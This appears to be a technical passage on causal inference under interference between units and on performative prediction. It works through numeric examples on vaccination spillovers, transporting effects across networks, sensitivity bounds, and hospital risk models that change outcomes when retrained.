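Suppose people commute between regions A and B, so the risk of infection in B is 0.02 plus 0.3 times the infected share of A. At first, 20% of people in A are infected, so the risk in B is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 8%. A vaccination campaign in A then cuts the infected share there to 5%, and the risk in B falls to 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 3.5%.

B's label, its residents' behavior, and the rule that produces its infections have not changed. But the environment node E is supposed to identify the distribution the data come from, and the value "B" now corresponds to two different distributions. An analyst who instead used E to represent the period would see the fall in infections and draw an arrow from E to infection in B, as if people there had become harder to infect.

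Interference also makes B a poor comparison for A. Infections fell by 15 points in A and by 4.5 points in B. If the analyst assumes that infections in A would have fallen as much as those in B without vaccines, the estimated effect of vaccination is 10.5 points. The true effect in A is 15 points, and the 4.5 points in B are a further benefit that the analyst has subtracted.

### Drawing the influence

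The simplest repair is to add a measured summary of A to the graph for B, which gives E → infected share in A → infection in B. Conditioning on the share blocks the path from E, so P(infection in B | share in A) is stable. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2025), in *Local Interference*, call such a summary an interference signature and treat it much like a confounder, comparing treated and untreated units that have the same recorded characteristics and the same signature.

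This requires a correct summary, no hidden confounding, and overlap, meaning that both treated and untreated units occur at every combination of characteristics and signature. The effects of the treatment and the interference must also be additive, unless the signature captures how they interact. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee prove that without additivity the treatment's own effect is not determined in general. In the pair of models they use for the proof, the signature must take the same value for all units, as it does when an analyst has data from only one period.

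The researchers tested the method on Swiss cantons, which could adopt stricter COVID-19 rules than the national baseline in the second half of 2020. Commuters might have carried the effects of these rules across cantonal borders. One signature was the share of adjacent cantons with strict rules, and another gave more weight to cantons whose capitals were close. Adjusting for either one did not noticeably change the estimated effect of the rules, so they added artificial interference to the data. Adjusting for the right signature then recovered the original estimate, while adjusting for the wrong one removed only part of the bias. The experiment shows that the method works when the form of the interference is known. But the researchers could not tell from the real data which form was right, or whether there was any interference.

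Another repair is to draw a separate copy of the graph for each region and join the copies with arrows. Vaccination in A points to infection in A, which points to infection in B, and E points only to vaccination in A. In this graph, d-separation gives the right answers again. The analyst needs to know which regions influence which others, and can pool data from the copies only if the copies share mechanisms. Data from two regions in one month also count as one observation of the joined graph, rather than two as in the ordinary graph.

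If infection travels in both directions, the joined graph has a cycle, as with the engine and the wheels. We can remove the cycle by unrolling the graph in time, so that infection in each region this week affects infection in the other next week. Suppose A's infected share next week is 0.176 plus 0.3 times B's infected share this week, and vaccination lowers the 0.176 to 0.0395. A and B then settle at the same figures as before, 20% and 8% without vaccination and 5% and 3.5% with it.

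Until the vaccination, the two regions' figures are the same every week, so even a year of weekly data can't show influence in either direction. Afterwards A falls to 6.4% in the first week and B to 3.9% in the second, and this delay is evidence that the change spread from A. Monthly figures would show both regions falling together, which warmer weather could explain equally well. Contagion can't be identified as a causal process from data at a single time point, so *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) joins the outcomes of two units by a line without an arrowhead when only such data are available.

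### Few environments

All these repairs need data in which the influence varies, and adding patients from the same month doesn't provide that variation. A million patient records from B in one month contain only one value of A's infected share. We can learn from them that the risk in B is 8%, but not how that risk depends on A's infected share.

Two months of data are hardly better, because the risks of 8% and 3.5% fit both the rule 0.02 + 0.3 × share and the rule 0.032 + 1.2 × share². If the share in A rose to 40%, the first rule would give a risk of 14% in B and the second 22.4%. Anything else that changed between the two months could also account for part of the fall in risk.

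The problem grows with the number of neighbours. If B and its five neighbours can each either vaccinate or not, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and B experiences only one at a time. Researchers therefore usually assume that only a summary matters, such as the share of neighbours that vaccinate. They often also assume that units influence one another only within separate clusters, such as villages (partial interference), so that each cluster counts as an independent observation. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) simulated 100 clusters and still found a small bias in two of its estimators of second-order spillovers. The bias vanished with more clusters, but few studies of hospitals or regions have even 100.

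### Carrying an effect to another network

The effect of a policy can differ between two populations because their members have different numbers of friends, even if each person would respond in the same way. Hoshino (2025), in *Evaluating Policy Effects under Network Interference without Network Information*, considers a trial on a network that researchers have mapped and a target population whose network has not been mapped. The effect of interest compares treating everyone with treating no one.

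Hoshino assumes that the average outcome is the same in both populations for people with the same treatment, exposure to treated friends, number of friends and recorded characteristics. The effect in the target also depends on how many friends people there have, which isn't known exactly, so the method gives bounds. Suppose treating everyone raises a person's outcome by 5 points, plus 3 for each friend they have. If people in the trial have four friends on average, the effect there is 17 points. If the average in the target could be anything from three to five, the effect there is between 14 and 20 points.

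The method can't handle a cause that belongs to the network as a whole, such as a village's trust in insurers. Such a cause has only one value in each network, just as A's infected share has only one value in each month. Hoshino points out that it makes generalising from one network to another impossible without further assumptions.

Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference*, assume that researchers have mapped the target's network too. Their example is a trial in Melbourne whose results the government wants to apply in Sydney. They extend Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagram with two nodes for the differences between the cities, neither of which points at the outcome. One points at people's characteristics and at how they come to be treated. The other points at the structure of the network around each person, the average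 characteristics of their friends, and how many of those friends are treated.

Let w stand for a person's own characteristics, position in the network and friends' average characteristics. If the outcome is independent of both selection nodes given w, in the graph without the arrows into the person's own treatment t and the friends' treatment level n, then

P\*(y | do(t, n)) = Σ_w P(y | do(t, n), w) P\*(w).

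This is the formula for reweighting by age, extended to reweight by the network around each person as well. It also requires that only the level n matter, not which friends receive the treatment, and that the trial include every kind of person found in the target, at every treatment level of interest.

Du and colleagues tested their method on real friendship networks from Twitch and Facebook, with simulated treatments and outcomes. On Twitch, its average error in estimating the spillover effect was 0.38, compared with 0.43 without the reweighting and 1.29 for a method that ignores the network. On Facebook, the errors were 0.88, 0.89 and 1.41, so the reweighting made almost no difference there. The method that ignores the network presumably estimates zero spillover, which would make its error roughly the size of the true effect. If so, the new method was off by about 30% of the effect on Twitch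 and 60% on Facebook.

The errors grew with the structural difference between the two networks (a correlation of about 0.65). This is useful because researchers can measure that difference before they have any outcomes from the target. The errors also grew when Du and colleagues added a hidden confounder, and the reweighting did not reduce them.

Du and colleagues also used an experiment in rural China that randomly assigned households to information sessions about weather insurance. The table shows the effect on take-up in percentage points. They predicted each region's effects from the other two regions and compared the predictions with that region's own results. The last column gives the plain average of the other two regions' results as a benchmark.

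| | Predicted by the method (95% interval) | Region's own result | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own session, region 1 | 8.5 (4.9 to 11.4) | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Own session, region 2 | 6.8 (2.7 to 9.2) | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Own session, region 3 | 5.6 (2.6 to 8.2) | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Friends' sessions, region 1 | 3.6 (−3.5 to 8.7) | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Friends' sessions, region 2 | 5.6 (0.4 to 9.0) | −0.7 | 3.9 |
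| Friends' sessions, region 3 | 1.5 (−1.4 to 5.8) | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The interval contained the region's own result in five of six cases, which Du and colleagues count as direct evidence that the method works on real networks. But the plain average came closer to that result in four of the six. The effect of attending a session hardly differed between regions, so there was little for the method to correct. Of the three intervals for the effect of friends' sessions, two contained the region's result but also zero, and the third contained neither. Hoshino used the same experiment but split the villages at random into source and target. The bounds were informative there too because the farmers all came from one population, which again left little to correct.

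Both methods allow for influence between people within each network but not between the two networks. If people in Melbourne tell their friends in Sydney about the programme, Sydney is in the same position as region B, and the analyst has to treat the two cities as one network.

### When nobody recorded the influence

Most datasets don't show who influences whom. Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, show that in that case the standard formulas for treatment effects estimate an average direct effect plus a bias. The average direct effect is the effect of a person's own treatment while other people's treatments vary as they normally do. Each part of the bias is the product of how strongly other people's treatments matter and how differently those treatments are distributed around treated and untreated people.

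Suppose a vaccine lowers a person's risk by 10 percentage points, and having all neighbours vaccinated instead of none lowers it by another 30. If 70% of a vaccinated person's neighbours are vaccinated, but only 40% of an unvaccinated person's, the vaccinated group's risk is 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 19 points lower. If both groups had the same share of vaccinated neighbours, the difference would be 10 points, however strong the interference.

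Owusu and Avila Márquez apply this to a study of whether temporary-agency jobs in Italy help people get permanent contracts. Agency workers compete with others for the same vacancies, but the data don't show who competed with whom. In simulations based on the Tuscan data, with a true direct effect of 18 points, the bias was zero when people took agency jobs independently of one another. A weak shared cause added little bias, 1.2 points when it led entire postcodes to take agency jobs together and 0.9 points when a shock of the same size affected the whole region. A strong regional shock added 15.8 points, nearly doubling the estimate.

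The data can't show which of these cases applies, because they contain only one outcome of the process that decided who took an agency job. Owusu and Avila Márquez therefore calculate how much dependence there can be before a conclusion no longer holds. They measure dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much the distributions of other people's treatments differ between the two groups. If other people's jobs can change someone's chance of a permanent contract by at most 50 percentage points, the Tuscan effect stays positive as long as the dependence is below 0.18/0.50 = 0.36.

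This measure can be far too pessimistic. In a trial that treats exactly 50 of 100 people, each treated person is alongside 49 other treated people, and each untreated person is alongside 50. The two distributions never overlap, so the measure reaches its maximum of 1 even though the counts differ by only one person. The paper gives tighter bounds for such cases, which depend on the treated share and assume that only this share matters.

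Ortyashov and Ghassami (2025), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Causal Inference Under Interference*, add hidden confounding and a change of population. They divide the total bias into four terms, each of which relates an error in the analyst's weights to one of the following:

- the outcomes people would have if none of their neighbours received the treatment,
- the spillover from neighbours,
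- the effect of a person's own treatment when no neighbour receives it,
- the difference that a person's own treatment makes to the spillover.

The last two terms arise only when the analyst applies the result to another population. Suppose a vaccine lowers risk by 10 points for people whose neighbours are unvaccinated and by 2 points for people whose neighbours are vaccinated. If 20% of people have vaccinated neighbours in the first population and 70% in the second, the average effect falls from 8.4 to 4.4 points, although the people are identical. The fourth term accounts for the entire drop.

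The analyst supplies a correlation and two standard deviations for every part of each term, or sets them to cautious values. Ortyashov and Ghassami don't apply the method to data. There are so many unknowns that using cautious values for all of them would probably give a range too wide to decide anything, so the method's main use may be to show which kind of missing knowledge matters most.

### Predictions that change outcomes

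A prediction system can also influence the environment it works in. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift that a model causes when people start using it. For instance, a bank's customers may change their finances to get a better credit score. The distribution of the data then depends on the model's parameters.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) represents this with an environment node E, called D in the paper, that records whether the system is in use. The inputs X and the model's parameters determine the prediction. People see the prediction and may act on it only when E = 1, so it has no effect on the outcome Y when E = 0. E and the parameters are indexes without a probability distribution. X and Y may have a hidden common cause, but the system must not change X.

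Suppose a hospital has high-risk and low-risk patients. Among high-risk patients, 60% suffer a complication without extra care and 5% with it. Among low-risk patients, 10% suffer one. A model flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, and doctors give extra care to a random 90% of flagged patients. After each period, the hospital retrains the model on that period's records.

| Period | Predicted risk for high-risk patients | Flagged? | Actual risk |
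|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (system not in use) | – | – | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | yes | 10.5% |
| 3 | 10.5% | no | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | yes | 10.5% |

The model trained on period 2 learns that high-risk patients do nearly as well as low-risk ones, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. The hospital then stops giving the care that made this true. No prediction for these patients can be accurate, because any prediction up to 50% leaves their risk at 60%, and any higher one prompts the care that lowers it to 10.5%.

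Boeken and colleagues define the deployment effect as the change in the average outcome when the system goes into use, and the retraining effect as the change when a new version replaces the old one. In a simulated example like this one, they estimate a deployment effect of −0.47 on the rate of bad outcomes and a retraining effect of +0.47, so retraining undoes the whole benefit. (The formula they print for the risk would give a deployment effect of only about −0.28, so the simulation evidently used a steeper curve.)

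### Correcting for the system's effect

For a system that gives warnings, the useful prediction is usually the risk without the system, P(Y | X, E = 0). Boeken and colleagues prove that records of X and Y from a period with the system in use don't determine it. They need further variables Z, such as the care each patient received, that meet three conditions:

- Y is independent of E and of the model's parameters given X and Z.
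- Someone measures X and Z both with and without the system.
- Every combination of X and Z that occurs in the target environment also occurs in the source.

The risk without the system is then

P(Y | X, E = 0) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z, E = 1) P(z | X, E = 0).

In the example, 100 of every 1,000 high-risk patients in period 2 get no extra care, and 60 of those 100 have a complication. Without the system nobody would get extra care, so the formula gives a risk of 60%. A model retrained in this way keeps flagging the same patients, which ends the cycle in the table.

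The first condition would fail if doctors withheld care from patients who looked healthier than their records suggest. Those 100 patients would then have a lower risk than the rest, and the hospital would also have to record what the doctors saw. Nobody can test this condition before the system is in use, because that environment has no outcomes yet.

Boeken and colleagues suggest a way to meet the second condition in advance. The hospital shows the prediction to one doctor and records the treatment that doctor would choose, while a second doctor who hasn't seen the prediction decides the actual treatment. Once the system is in use, the hospital can ask doctors which treatment they plan before it shows them the prediction.

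The third condition rules out hospitals where doctors act on every flag. Every high-risk patient there would receive care in period 2, so the records would not show their risk without it. As described, the simulation by Boeken and colleagues has this problem, because everyone above the threshold receives the action when the system is in use, and nobody does otherwise. They still recover the right curve after deployment, presumably because the curve fitted to people below the threshold happens to extend correctly to those above it, which may not hold for real risks.

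*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) takes another approach and gives the model its own prediction as an input, so that it learns how outcomes depend on what it predicts. In the hospital example, it could learn that a high prediction leads to a 10.5% risk and a low one to 60%. The results depend heavily on the rule for choosing among the possible predictions. One rule picks the prediction most likely to come true, while another picks the one that leads to the best outcome, whether or not it is accurate. The paper acknowledges the ethical problem with using a model to steer people towards an outcome someone has chosen for them.

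### Retraining loops

Retraining gives the graph a new kind of arrow. The outcomes in one period determine the next model's parameters, which determine its predictions, which affect the next outcomes:

outcomes in period 1 → model in period 2 → predictions in period 2 → outcomes in period 2 → model in period 3.

A hospital may also switch the model off after bad results, in which case earlier outcomes cause E. This breaks the assumption that nothing in the system causes the environment. Boeken and colleagues keep the assumption within each period, where the model is fixed before any patient arrives, and let past data determine the settings for the next period.

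Chance events in one period can therefore determine the next environment. Suppose a small hospital sees 20 high-risk patients in period 1. There is about a one-in-eight chance that nine or fewer of them suffer a complication. The model then estimates their risk at 45% or less and flags no high-risk patients in period 2, so the risk for those patients is 60% instead of 10.5%. Two hospitals with identical patients and doctors can end up in different environments this way.

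The loop also makes E = 1 too coarse a label. The system is in use in both periods 2 and 3, but pooling equal numbers of high-risk patients from them gives a risk of about 35%, which is wrong for both. The analyst needs to record which version of the model was running and treat each version as a separate environment. As with the regions, thousands of patients may come from only three or four environments, and these are not independent, because each was shaped by the one before it.

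*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that retraining is the main response to such shifts in practice. Retraining isn't always harmful. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model's performance on a sample predicts its performance in the population when both react to the predictions. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the sample but is wrong about everyone else. They find that the more a model changes the world, the less one can learn from the resulting data, but that retraining on altered samples can improve the guarantees. These guarantees concern how accurately a model predicts, which is a different aim from warning doctors about patients who need help.

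Boeken and colleagues assume that, within each period, one patient's prediction doesn't affect another patient's outcome. This assumption fails if care is scarce. Suppose the hospital can give extra care to 900 patients, and a new version of the model starts to flag a second group of 1,000 patients. If the groups share the places equally, only 45% of the first group get care, and their risk rises from 10.5% to about 35%, although their inputs and predictions are the same as before. The hospital can still correct for this afterwards using records of who received care. But it can't foresee the change just by asking doctors what they would do for each patient, because the answer depends on how many other patients the model flags.
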